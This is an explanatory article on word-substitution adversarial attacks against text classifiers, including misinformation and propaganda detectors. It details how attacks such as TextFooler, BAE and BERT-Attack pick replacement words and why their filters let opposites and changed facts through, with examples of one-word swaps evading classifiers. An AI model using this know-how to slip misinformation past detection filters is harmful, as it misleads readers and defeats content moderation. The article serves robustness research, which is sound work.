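# When word swaps in adversarial text change the facts: synonyms, opposites and meaning preservation in tweets and news claims

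## What is an adversarial tweet, and what must it leave unchanged?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews or credible and non-credible posts. An adversarial example is a text that has been slightly altered in a way that makes a classifier change its answer, although the correct answer should have stayed the same. Researchers build such texts to find out how easily a classifier fails, and they call the model under attack the victim classifier. A common method is the lexical substitution attack, an automatic search that replaces single words, nominally with synonyms, until the victim classifier gives a different answer.

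The new words are often not synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found that a large share of the words chosen by four widely used substitution methods break the sentence's grammar or lose its meaning. This matters most in fact-bearing text, whose point is a checkable statement about who, what, where, when or how many. Many tweets and news claims are fact-bearing, and one wrong word can change what they assert.

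The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) describe a standard case in *Elephant in the Room*, where someone adds noise to a photograph of a panda and the classifier reports with high confidence that the animal is a gibbon. The noise is too faint for people to see, so the right answer is clearly still a panda. But Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust!* that an attack on text has to replace whole characters or words, so the change is never completely invisible. Someone then has to decide whether the old and new versions mean the same thing.

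*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers, with an invented example. A foreign actor wants to spread panic with the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" The platform has seen such messages before (similar ones circulated in Poland in 2020), and its filter blocks the post. The actor then replaces "approaching" with "coming". If the filter lets the new version through, the filter is at fault, because no reader would care about the difference.

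Let f be the victim classifier, x the original text and x* the altered one, and suppose that f classifies x correctly. Then x* is an adversarial example if three things hold:

- f(x) ≠ f(x*), so the classifier changes its answer;
- sim(x, x*) ≥ t, so some score of similarity between the two texts reaches a threshold t;
- the correct label of x* is the same as the correct label of x.

A program can check the first two conditions. The third depends on what a competent reader would say about the new text, and most papers assume it holds. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, put only the first two into their formula and state the third in prose, requiring that human readers still give the text the same class. The formula in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives every altered text the original's label, relying on a word list that makes this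 label likely to be right. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) is more explicit. It posits an oracle that always knows the true label and notes that ordinary synonym swapping does not guarantee that the oracle will label both texts the same, although it also cites human evaluations in which meaning and label survived most of the time. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, still define the attacker's problem as maximising fluency and similarity while changing the classifier's answer, with no separate term in the formula for the new text's correct label.

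With images, a strict enough threshold can more or less replace the third condition, since a picture that looks like the original panda is still a picture of a panda. With text, Przybyła and colleagues see no easy way to pick a threshold that guarantees the class stays the same. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) points out that, without any check on meaning, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid alteration of "he's very adversarial", even though a machine translation system should translate the two sentences differently.

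### How the search proceeds

Here is a constructed tweet, which nobody posted:

> Three hikers found alive north of the fire line, police say.

Suppose that a classifier labels a tweet credible and a tester wants to know how firmly it holds that label. The attack program first ranks the words. In the version by Jin and colleagues, it deletes each word in turn, records how far the classifier's confidence falls, and puts the words that cause the largest drops first. Starting with the top-ranked word, the program compiles a candidate set of possible replacements, which may come from a thesaurus, a map of words that occur in similar contexts, or a language model. It then applies filters, which papers call constraints, to discard candidates that are, for example, the wrong part of speech or have too low a similarity score. It tries each remaining candidate in the tweet and queries the classifier.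 If a candidate changes the label, the search stops and counts as a success. If none does, the program keeps the replacement that lowered the confidence most and moves to the next word.

Chiang and Lee call this scheme the canonical pipeline. Attacks vary in how they order the words, where they get candidates and how strict the filters are. *Breaking BERT* (2025) applies the scheme to tweet sentiment. It accepts only synonyms with the same part of speech, on the reasoning that these keep the tweet's overall message consistent.

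Przybyła and colleagues report an attack on a classifier that detects propaganda techniques. The original sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and said that one could only see the Trump administration as firm with Russia. The classifier labelled it propaganda with 94.76% certainty. The attack program tried 26 reformulations and ended up changing only "Despite" to "Given". The classifier then classified the sentence as not propaganda, with 54.65% certainty.

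Researchers usually summarize many such runs with the attack success rate, which Hauser and colleagues define as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. An attack succeeds if the altered text changes the classifier's answer and passes the filters. No person reads the text during the loop, so the rate is only as good as the filters. Xu and colleagues remark that attacks on text would be trivial if the correct label were allowed to change, since a program could beat a sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful".

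### What the new text has to keep

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts what different papers had demanded of adversarial examples into four requirements. It illustrates each requirement by changing a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", in a way that breaks it.

1. **Meaning.** The new text should mean what the old one did. "A winter's day" fails.
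2. **Grammar.** The swap should introduce no new errors. "Shall I compares thee" fails, although the meaning is intact.
3. **Small edit.** The two strings should overlap closely. A version full of misspellings and digits in place of letters fails, even if a patient reader can decode it.
4. **No suspicion.** The text should not look tampered with. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and means the same, but Shakespeare never used "gonna".

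Morris and colleagues do not claim that every attack must meet all four requirements. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, but people who download a pirated document know that somebody altered it and do not mind. What looks suspicious also depends on the setting. A mistake that would stand out in an academic paper may go unnoticed in a child's homework, and presumably in a tweet. The requirement to preserve meaning is harder to relax, because it is the usual reason for believing that the correct label has not changed. Word swaps do break this requirement in practice. In one of the altered film reviews that Morris and colleagues collected, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" had become "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

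Semantic drift is any difference in meaning between the original and the altered text. Four variants of the constructed tweet show different kinds of drift, which matter in different ways.

Replacing "police" with the near-synonym "officers" barely changes the meaning. "Officers" is slightly vaguer, since it could include fire officers, but a reader learns the same thing about the hikers.

Replacing "north" with "south" changes the place the tweet reports. Dictionaries list the two words as opposites, but the swap doesn't negate the tweet, which still says that three hikers are alive, only somewhere else. Replacing "north" with "east" would also change the place. "East" is a sister term of "north", meaning a word of the same category that is neither its synonym nor its opposite. In the same way, 1987 is a sister term of 1986.

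Replacing "alive" with "dead" reverses the text's meaning on the point that made it news.

"Three hikers find alive north of the fire line" is ungrammatical. Most readers will correct "find" to "found", though they may at first think the hikers found someone. Chiang and Lee put swaps between forms of the same word in a separate category, because it is hard to say whether such a swap matches the sense of the original word. They observe that these swaps keep the meaning but are mostly ungrammatical.

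Existing scales for human judges separate these cases fairly well, though they don't all use the same criteria. Michel and colleagues use six levels, from 0 for unrelated or meaningless text to 5 for equal meaning in well-formed English. "Officers" would score 5 or close to it, and "find" would score 4, for equal meaning with an unnatural expression. "South" fits level 2, "Some key information is different", and "dead" belongs there or lower. Przybyła and colleagues, in their manual analysis, distinguish synonymous, typographic and grammatical changes from small and large semantic ones, and have a separate class for changes confined to unimportant sentences of a long text. They classify a semantic change as small or large depending on whether the credibility label is likely to still apply, so a changed fact can count as either.

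Word swaps can change a text's meaning even when they are meant to preserve it. The service *perturber* (2026) generates variants of a text that should keep its meaning. A language model judged that the meaning was the same in every pair where the service had changed only formatting, and in 74% of the pairs where it had changed words. The 74% figure is rough because it relies on a language model's judgment and the model scored only 313 pairs across all types of change.

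### The same label and a different fact

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) distinguishes meaning preservation from label preservation, which are easy to confuse. Meaning preservation is a relation between the original and altered texts, while label preservation is a relation between their correct labels. Suppose an attack changes "north" to "south" in a film review that praises "a tense little thriller, shot in north London". The review is as positive as before, so the sentiment label still holds, but the review is now false if the reviewer had the location right. This may be acceptable when testing a sentiment classifier, since the filming location should not affect the label, but the result is not evidence that the attack preserves meaning.

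A word swap can also preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine an attack that replaces "why" with "wherefore" in the input to a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English.

The propaganda sentence from the BODEGA run looks like a real case of the London kind. Przybyła and colleagues count it as a good-quality example with a small change in meaning. The label probably survives, because the phrase about the left's hysteria is still there. But the hysteria counts against the conclusion after "despite" and supports it after "given". The swap therefore changes the writer's argument, which a label for propaganda technique does not measure.

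How much drift a label can register depends on the question that the classifier answers. For the constructed tweet, two simple questions give this result:

| Swap | Kind of change | Same assertion? | Good or bad news? | About a wildfire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police → officers | near-synonym | yes, or nearly | good | yes |
| north → south | changed place | no | good | yes |
| alive → dead | reversal | no, the opposite | bad | yes |
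| found → find | ungrammatical | yes, after repair | good | yes |

A check on the topic label passes all four variants. A check on sentiment catches the reversal and misses the changed place.

Researchers developed and tested these attacks largely on these two kinds of label. Of the five classification datasets that Jin and colleagues attacked, three contain film or business reviews labelled by sentiment and a fourth contains news labelled by topic. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) likewise describes label preservation as changing the classifier's output while a human reader still finds the original sentiment. A review's sentiment depends on a few evaluative words, so the names, places and numbers around them can change without affecting it. Jin and colleagues asked human judges about similarity as well as class, but the classification texts they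 used for this came from the film reviews. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of "meaning-preserving" attacks on Bangla text, enforces meaning with an automatic similarity score and lists among its limitations that human annotators have not yet confirmed the meaning or the labels. It adds that the score can overestimate preservation in very short utterances, a caution that also applies to tweets.

The fifth classification dataset in the study by Jin and colleagues covers fake news, where an article's truth is what matters. Its articles average 885 words, so a single altered place name is a very small part of what a reader takes in. The constructed tweet has eleven words, and only "north" indicates which side of the fire line the hikers are on.

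## Why do opposites and unrelated words turn up as replacements?

A lexical substitution attack can only insert words from its candidate set, so whether "alive" can become "dead" in the tweet about the hikers depends first on where the attack gets its candidates. The best-known attacks use a thesaurus, a table of word vectors, or a language model that fills gaps in sentences. None of these sources checks whether the new word means the same as the old one in that sentence, and each leads to different kinds of errors.

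### Synonyms of the wrong sense

PWWS ("probability weighted word saliency"), a 2019 attack, takes its candidates from WordNet, a lexical database of English that divides each word into senses and gives each sense a definition and a set of synonyms. PWWS pools the synonyms of all a word's senses without identifying which sense the sentence uses. Chiang and Lee illustrate the problem with the verb "recommend". In a film review that reads "I highly recommend it", the verb means "express a good opinion of", and the only other word in WordNet's set for that sense is "commend". When a travel agent recommends staying at home during a pandemic, the verb means "push for something", a sense WordNet groups with "urge" and "advocate". Because PWWS pools both sets, "I highly urge it" is as eligible as "I highly commend it" in the film review. According to Hauser and colleagues, PWWS has no further filters,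 so nothing later removes "urge".

Chiang and Lee counted how often this happens. They took 4,140 adversarial examples that PWWS had made from AG News, a collection of short news items sorted into world, sports, business and science. The classifier under attack was a version of Google's BERT language model. They used a software toolkit to guess the sense of each original word, then sorted all 26,600 swaps. Only 5,398 swaps (20.2%) replaced the word with a synonym for the right sense, while 20,055 (75.4%) used a synonym for a wrong sense. About 3.8% changed only the form of the word. On average, each altered text contained nearly five wrong-sense words.

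These figures are approximate. An appendix table for the same attack, classifier and total number of swaps gives 16.2% for the right sense and 73.2% for a wrong one. The toolkit can also misidentify a word's sense, and WordNet splits senses so finely that a synonym from a neighbouring sense sometimes reads well. But both counts put about three quarters of the swaps in the wrong-sense group. Hauser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from readers' ratings, finding that WordNet's words are often related to the original in a way that doesn't fit the context.

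To avoid picking convenient examples, Chiang and Lee print the first and last successful attacks in the dataset for each method. The first one for PWWS changes the headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Each replacement is a synonym for some sense of the original word. "Study" can mean an academic field, for which WordNet lists "bailiwick", and "grant" can mean "yield", as in granting a point. In the next sentence, "A company" becomes "amp company" because "A" is also the abbreviation for ampere.

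Their last example is less garbled but distorts the facts more. In the original item, a scientist who had analysed Viktor Yushchenko's blood says the Ukrainian presidential candidate was poisoned with dioxin. PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage". The sentence is still grammatical, but it now means that the scientist analysed Yushchenko's ancestry, which would not be evidence of poisoning.

Swaps that only change a word's form probably arise because WordNet stores words in their base form. A lookup for "wins" can return "win", which a program that compares strings counts as a different word. The swap then turns "Company wins grant" into the ungrammatical "Company win grant". Chiang and Lee also put changes of word class in this group. Changing "I highly recommend it" to "I highly recommendation it" would be an example.

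WordNet lists antonyms separately from synonyms, and PWWS uses only the synonyms. Chiang and Lee found no antonyms among PWWS's swaps against any of four victim classifiers. A thesaurus attack on the hikers tweet is therefore unlikely to turn "alive" into "dead", but it could easily turn "found" into "establish", because "found" is also a verb meaning to set something up.

### Why opposites have similar vectors

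Other attacks use word vectors to find candidate replacements. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, computed from the words that occur near a given word in a large body of text. The method relies on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words with similar or related meanings appear in similar contexts. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The words that have the highest cosines with a given word are its nearest neighbours, and an attack can use them as candidates.

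Opposites also appear in similar contexts. People are found alive or found dead, and a town can lie north or south of a river. A program that learns only from surrounding words therefore has little information to distinguish such pairs. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. For "east", they were "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". For "expensive", they included "cheaper" and "inexpensive" as well as "pricey" and "costly". For "British", the first two were "American" and "Australian".

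Words with similar vectors can stand in several different relations to each other.

- "Alive" and "dead" are complementary opposites. They leave no middle ground, so a hiker who is not alive is dead.
- "North" and "south" are directional opposites, which point opposite ways along one line. A place that is not north of the fire line need not be south of it, since it could be to the east.
- "British" and "American" are sister terms, like "east" and "north". They are alternatives on a list that may have many entries.

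Word vectors barely distinguish "dead" from "alive", or 1986 from 1987, because the words in each pair appear in similar contexts. Dictionaries record only some of these differences. For example, WordNet lists "dead" as the antonym of "alive", but no dictionary lists 1987 as the antonym of 1986.

### Pushing opposites apart

Mrkšić and colleagues proposed a repair called counter-fitting while working on dialogue systems, where a program that treats "cheap" as a synonym of "expensive" will suggest the wrong restaurants. Counter-fitting adjusts a finished set of word vectors to agree better with a list of known synonyms and antonyms.

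Define the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, and let d′ be their distance after the move. The procedure minimises a cost with three terms:

1. **Antonym repel.** Each listed antonym pair adds max(0, 1 − d′). The cost falls as the two words move apart and reaches zero when their vectors are at right angles.
2. **Synonym attract.** Each listed synonym pair adds d′, so the cost falls as the two words move together.
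3. **Vector space preservation.** Each pair that started within a distance of 0.2 adds max(0, d′ − d). This penalises the procedure for separating words that were close neighbours before.

The three terms have equal weight. The program adjusts the vectors in small steps to lower the total, which takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

Suppose, as an invented example, that "alive" and "dead" start with a cosine of 0.7, or a distance of 0.3. They are a listed pair, so they add 0.7 to the penalty, and the program lowers it by turning their vectors away from each other. Now suppose that 1986 and 1987 start with a cosine of 0.9. They are not a listed pair, so the first term doesn't apply. The third term does, because they started within 0.2 of each other, and it penalizes any movement apart. This term, which protects the useful information in the vectors, therefore also helps keep unlisted sister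 terms together.

The word lists limit how much counter-fitting can repair. Mrkšić and colleagues took antonyms from WordNet and the Paraphrase Database, a large automatically built collection of paraphrases, and synonyms from the Paraphrase Database only. This gave them 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of the 76,427 most frequent words in a collection of film subtitles. Even if no word appeared in more than one antonym pair, the pairs would cover only about a third of the vocabulary.

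Mrkšić and colleagues report the word pairs on which one set of vectors, Paragram, disagreed most with human ratings of similarity. "South, north" is among the false synonyms, pairs that the vectors made far too similar. The pair is in the word lists, and counter-fitting corrected it. In the GloVe vectors, counter-fitting removed the other compass points from the neighbours of "east", leaving "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". An attack that uses counter-fitted vectors should therefore seldom replace "north" with "south".

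Counter-fitting left other false synonyms of the same general kind too close together, including "groom" and "bride", and "dinner" and "breakfast". It sometimes corrects a pair that no list contains, because moving one word also shifts its neighbours, as happened with "happiness" and "luck". But these corrections are side effects and may not reach the pairs that matter in a news item.

Mrkšić and colleagues did separate sister terms in one case, the restaurant system. They declared all values of a category to be antonyms, so that the vectors for "Chinese" and "Indian" were pushed apart, as were those for "cheap" and "expensive". This is feasible when the system has only a few categories, each with a fixed set of values. News would need lists of all countries, companies, diseases, years and amounts of money, and the general-purpose vectors that attacks use come without such lists.

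Later methods used more data. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) criticises counter-fitting for moving each listed pair without considering where other words are, and corrects this by comparing the pair with other examples in the same batch. *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment* (2017) uses 380,873 antonym pairs, about thirty times as many as Mrkšić and colleagues had. Longer lists catch more opposites, but even a very long thesaurus won't list Singapore and Malaysia as opposites.

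### Nearest neighbours in practice

The genetic attack introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) starts with 60 altered versions of the original text. It combines the more successful ones at random and alters the results again, for up to 20 rounds. For each alteration, the program picks a word at random, finds its eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors and drops any beyond a fixed distance. It keeps the four that a language model scores as most likely in that context, and inserts the one that pushes the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. Alzantot and colleagues say they use counter-fitting "to ensure that the nearest neighbors are synonyms". Counter-fitting makes synonyms more likely but, for the reasons above, can't ensure them.

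The neighbours used in this attack vary between implementations. Many researchers run published attacks with the software library *TextAttack* (2020), which takes the eight candidates from counter-fitted Paragram vectors instead of GloVe.

TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, considers a wider range of replacements. It takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7, then discards those with a different part of speech. Jin and colleagues chose these values as a compromise, because more neighbours or a lower threshold would increase variety but reduce similarity. The version that Hauser and colleagues tested accepts a cosine similarity as low as 0.5.

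In Chiang and Lee's examples, TextFooler replaces some words with sister terms. A headline about arthritis patients in Singapore became one about "bursitis patients in Malaysia", and in the doctors' warning that followed, the United States became the "United Nations". In a report on a private spaceflight competition, a prize of 10 million dollars became 10 billion. Counter-fitting isn't designed to separate any of these pairs. A part-of-speech check doesn't help either, because sister terms are normally the same part of speech.

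Vectors also have the same problem with word senses as a thesaurus. A standard set has only one vector for all of a word's senses. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE* that such an attack may change "poor" to "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor". Chiang and Lee list the 30 nearest neighbours for "Team" in the spaceflight headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", which include "squad" and "group" but also "machine", "computer" and "appliance". The neighbours they list for "Sets" include "betting", "gambling" and "toys".

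Researchers still use word vectors to build attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents a genetic attack that uses GloVe to guide its search towards replacements the paper calls "contextually-plausible".

### Filling the gap

To handle words like "broke", Garg and Ramakrishnan use a masked language model, such as BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. An attack can hide a word of the original text, have the model predict what might go there, and use the top predictions as the candidate set. The predictions depend on the whole sentence, so they tend to be grammatical and to fit the topic.

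Take the hikers tweet and hide one word:

> Three hikers found ___ north of the fire line, police say.

"Alive", "dead", "safe" and "injured" all fit the gap after "hikers found". The remaining words show that the gap describes the hikers' condition, but only the hidden word showed what that condition was. Even a perfect model of English could only estimate how often news reports use each word in that position, and could not recover the one used in this report.

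Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate the risk with "the food was good", where BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good". Their attack, BAE, takes the 50 most likely words for the gap and applies two filters. The first uses an automatic similarity score to compare the meaning of the old and new sentences, and the second compares parts of speech. Since "good" and "bad" are both adjectives, only the first filter can remove "bad".

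BERT-Attack tries to reduce the problem at its source. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, note that if someone hides the last word of "I like the cat", then "dog" is just as fluent an answer. They therefore leave the original word visible and ask BERT for its likeliest words at that position. The model can then favour words that resemble "cat", and the program needs only one pass through the model to get candidates for the whole text. (Chiang and Lee describe the two attacks the other way round, with BERT-Attack hiding the word and BAE leaving it visible. Both original papers say otherwise.)

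Leaving the word visible to BERT doesn't keep opposites out of the candidate set. Because BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, Li and colleagues use a dictionary to remove antonyms, but only when the victim classifier judges sentiment. They also attacked classifiers of news topics and of fake news, where the antonyms stay in. This makes sense if the aim is only to protect the label, but it allows reversals of meaning in the texts whose facts matter most. Li and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the candidates can sometimes be antonyms or irrelevant words.

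Smaller changes of fact also count as successes. In one example that Li and colleagues present as consistent in meaning with the original, "Some rooms have balconies" becomes "Many rooms have balconies". Both sentences can be true, but they make different claims about how many rooms have balconies.

CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, does not ask for a fixed number of guesses. It hides a word and forms the candidate set

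Z = { z : p(z | rest of the text) > k and sim(x, x with z) > ℓ },

where p is the probability that a masked model gives to the word z, sim is a similarity score for the two texts, and k and ℓ are thresholds. From this set it picks the word that most lowers the victim classifier's confidence in the correct label. CLARE can also insert a word, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend", or merge two words into one.

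Neither condition requires z to be a synonym. The first measures how well z fits the context, and "dead" can fit as well as "alive". The second is only as good as the similarity score. Li and colleagues explain that CLARE changes each position only once to avoid, for example, merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then replacing "Seattle" with "Boston". The rule still allows the first change, which already names a different city.

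Masked models produce more fluent text. On AG News, CLARE's successful examples averaged 0.17 more grammatical errors than the originals, compared with 1.43 more for TextFooler, and CLARE changed 6.1% of the words while TextFooler changed 23.3%. When the text being tested states facts, this fluency also makes changes to those facts harder to notice. Readers can tell that something is wrong with "amp company", but a fluent sentence with the wrong city in it looks like ordinary news.

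### What a candidate set contains

Chiang and Lee also measured the contents of candidate sets directly. They took the AG News items that TextFooler had attacked and, for each word it had replaced, drew 30 candidates from counter-fitted vectors and 30 from BERT by each of the two methods. They then sorted the candidates by their relation to the original word, using WordNet as the reference. These are the average numbers per set of 30:

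| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Another form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Antonyms are rare. Counter-fitted vectors produced practically none, as counter-fitting should ensure for listed pairs. BERT produced about one in every 11 sets when the original word was visible and one in every 17 when it was hidden. Leaving the word visible brought in more synonyms but also slightly more antonyms, as expected if the visible word attracts related words of every kind.

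Synonyms are nearly as rare. The best source supplied little more than one per set, usually of the wrong sense, and between 91% and 96% of the candidates had none of the listed relations to the original word. This is partly because most words have few synonyms. The synonym list that Mrkšić and colleagues used averages less than one per word, and even the much larger list in *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment* averages only 11.7 across all senses of a word. A program set to generate 30 or 50 candidates will therefore run out of synonyms early and fill the remaining places with other words. Attackers still have a reason to generate many candidates, because each one is another chance to change the classifier's answer. Li and colleagues found that BERT-Attack's success rose with the size of its candidate set.

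Chiang and Lee describe the large remainder as mostly unrelated words, and the sets they print support this, although they did not ask human judges to rate the words. When "Private" was hidden in "Second Private Team", BERT's guesses included "google", "my" and "chapter". WordNet also misses some acceptable paraphrases, so a few words in this group may be harmless.

Some of the others produce fluent sentences that are false. The same list for "Private" contains "ukrainian" and "baltimore", and swapping in the first gives the false headline "Second Ukrainian Team Sets Launch Date". Sister terms like these have no separate category in the table, because WordNet lists them as neither synonyms nor antonyms of the original. A swap from Singapore to Malaysia, or from million to billion, therefore counts as "none of these", along with the gibberish.

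Counts based on WordNet also miss a few reversals. One headline begins "The Race is On", and BERT's guesses for "On" include "over", whether the word is hidden or visible. "The Race is Over" means the opposite, but WordNet's antonym for "on" is "off". The figures of 0 to 0.09 per set are therefore best read as counts of dictionary antonyms and a lower bound on reversals.

The candidate sets in the table are unfiltered. Chiang and Lee also sorted the swaps in successful adversarial examples, and the counts here are for BERT classifiers on AG News. Of TextFooler's 49,510 swaps, none was a listed antonym and 90.9% had none of the listed relations. Of BAE's 2,380 swaps, eight (0.34%) were antonyms and 89.4% had none of the listed relations. With TextFooler-Adj, a version of TextFooler with stricter filters, about 43% of swaps only changed the word's form, as when "world oil market" became "world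 oil marketed", and another 43% had none of the listed relations. Chiang and Lee did not count swaps for BERT-Attack or CLARE, so there is no comparable figure for the attack that keeps antonyms in its candidate set outside sentiment tasks.

The counts give little sign that the search itself favours opposites, even though it picks whichever candidate lowers the classifier's confidence most, and a word that changes the meaning might be expected to do that well. Antonyms made up 0.2% of BERT's candidates with the word hidden and 0.34% of BAE's swaps, a difference that rests on eight words. AG News is a poor test, though, because replacing a word with its opposite need not affect a topic classifier. On film reviews, where opposites should affect the classifier more, TextFooler still made only 21 antonym swaps out of about 132,000, but its counter-fitted vectors offered hardly any antonyms.

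A reversal such as "alive" to "dead" is the starkest form of semantic drift, but it is far from the most common. An attack on the hikers tweet is much more likely to insert a word that makes no sense there, or to change the hikers' location, than to say that they died.

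## Why do the attacks' own filters let changed meanings through?

Most candidate replacements for a word are unsuitable, so an attack depends on its filters to remove them. Published attacks use four kinds of filter, but none compares the claims in the original and altered texts.

A word filter computes the cosine between the vectors of the old and new words, usually counter-fitted vectors, and rejects the swap if the cosine is below a threshold. A sentence filter compares the original and altered texts in the same way, using a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a single vector. Most attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Many attacks compare only a window of 15 words, the replaced word and seven on each side, because a single swap hardly changes the vector of a long text. A part-of-speech filter requires the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one,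 though TextFooler and BAE let nouns and verbs replace each other. A few attacks also run a grammar checker, such as LanguageTool.

The table gives the thresholds that Hauser and colleagues list for four attacks. The last row and the part-of-speech entry for TextFooler come from Chiang and Lee.

| Attack | Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | Other filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | part of speech |
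| BERT-Attack | none | 0.2 | at most 40% of words replaced |
| BAE | none | 0.936 | part of speech |
| PWWS | none | none | none |
| TextFooler-Adj | 0.9 | 0.98 | part of speech, LanguageTool |

Other papers give different figures for some of these attacks. TextFooler's official sentence threshold is 0.841 on an angular scale, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.878. For BERT-Attack, Chiang and Lee report thresholds that vary by dataset and go up to 0.7. By either set of figures, BERT-Attack has the loosest sentence filter of the attacks that use one, and neither it nor BAE has a word filter.

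### Which words a word filter removes

Chiang and Lee tested the word filter on the AG News items that TextFooler had attacked. For each replaced word, they collected synonyms for the right sense, synonyms for a wrong sense, antonyms, other forms of the word, and random words. They measured how well a cosine similarity threshold could separate the right-sense synonyms from each of the other groups.

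Chiang and Lee measure a filter by the area under its precision-recall curve. At any threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. The area is 1 for a perfect filter and, according to Chiang and Lee, 0.5 for a random one.

The area was 0.980 against antonyms, so a threshold separates them from right-sense synonyms almost perfectly. But these antonyms came from WordNet, which also supplied pairs for counter-fitting, so the test largely covers pairs that counter-fitting had already moved apart. The test did not include sister terms such as 1986 and 1987.

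Against wrong-sense synonyms the area was only 0.627. This follows from having one vector for all of a word's senses.

For other forms of the same word it was 0.433, which is worse than random. "Recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is, so raising the threshold removes synonyms before it removes ungrammatical word forms. This helps explain why TextFooler-Adj, which has the strictest word filter in the table, so often changes only a word's form.

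Random words were easy to remove, with areas of 0.900 for frequent words and 0.919 for rare ones. But attacks don't draw their candidates at random, which makes this result less reassuring. TextFooler takes a word's nearest neighbours in a set of counter-fitted vectors, and its word filter then uses the same vectors. The filter can shorten the list of candidates, but it can't correct a mistake in the vectors. If the vectors place Singapore close to Malaysia, the swap passes both steps.

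### Why opposites pass the sentence filter

To test the sentence filter, Chiang and Lee took the same news items and replaced one to ten of the words that TextFooler had changed. Each time, they used only one kind of substitute, such as antonyms or synonyms with the right sense, and computed the USE similarity over the 15-word window.

As Chiang and Lee replaced more words, the similarity fell about as fast for synonyms as for antonyms, and whether the synonyms fitted the sense made little difference. Even random frequent words left the average similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, so a threshold of 0.2 rejects almost nothing. However many words they replaced, the scores of the different groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate valid swaps from invalid ones. The similarities were higher still when they compared whole texts instead of windows.

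These findings are compatible with the word filter's score of 0.980 on antonyms because they concern different filters. A word filter with counter-fitted vectors can stop a listed antonym. BAE has no such filter, and BERT-Attack removes antonyms only in sentiment tasks. In a news item, swapping "alive" for "dead" therefore only has to pass the sentence-vector check and, in BAE, a part-of-speech check. This explanation fits the finished attacks against BERT on AG News, where TextFooler made no antonym swaps and BAE made eight. When Hauser and colleagues added a word filter with a threshold of 0.5 to BERT-Attack, its success rate on AG News fell from 79.43% to 20.72%.

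A high sentence-similarity threshold does not make up for the lack of a word filter. BAE has the highest sentence threshold of the four attacks that Hauser and colleagues compared, yet human raters gave its swaps the lowest scores for preserving meaning. Still, across all four attacks, raters were more likely to accept a swap if its word or sentence similarity was high.

The sentence filter may not run on tweets. According to notes in TextAttack's code for BAE, which come from correspondence about the original program, the original lowers the sentence threshold to 0.1 for texts shorter than the 15-word window, which means "almost always accepting the new text". TextAttack's own version skips the check for such texts. The constructed tweet about the hikers has eleven words, so only BAE's part-of-speech filter applies, and it allows a swap between "alive" and "dead" because both are adjectives.

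The original BAE has another weakness in longer texts, because it compares each new version with the one just before the latest swap instead of the original text. A series of small changes can therefore pass one at a time even if together they change the text a lot. TextAttack's implementation avoids this by always comparing with the original text.

### What the grammar checker misses

LanguageTool can't reject a swap of "dead" for "alive", because the sentence is grammatical with either word. Chiang and Lee tested whether it at least catches wrong verb forms. They took 1,039 texts from AG News in which LanguageTool had found no errors and changed the verbs by a rule that always makes the sentence ungrammatical. For example, "Michael Phelps won the gold medal" became "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal". On average, they changed 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97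 errors per text.

The grammar checker misses many verb errors. The word filter's strict thresholds also favour other forms of the same word, such as "Voted" for "Vote", and together these account for much of the odd grammar in TextFooler-Adj's output. Such errors usually distort the facts less than a fluent swap of one place for another, which grammar checkers aren't designed to catch.

### Attacking the filter itself

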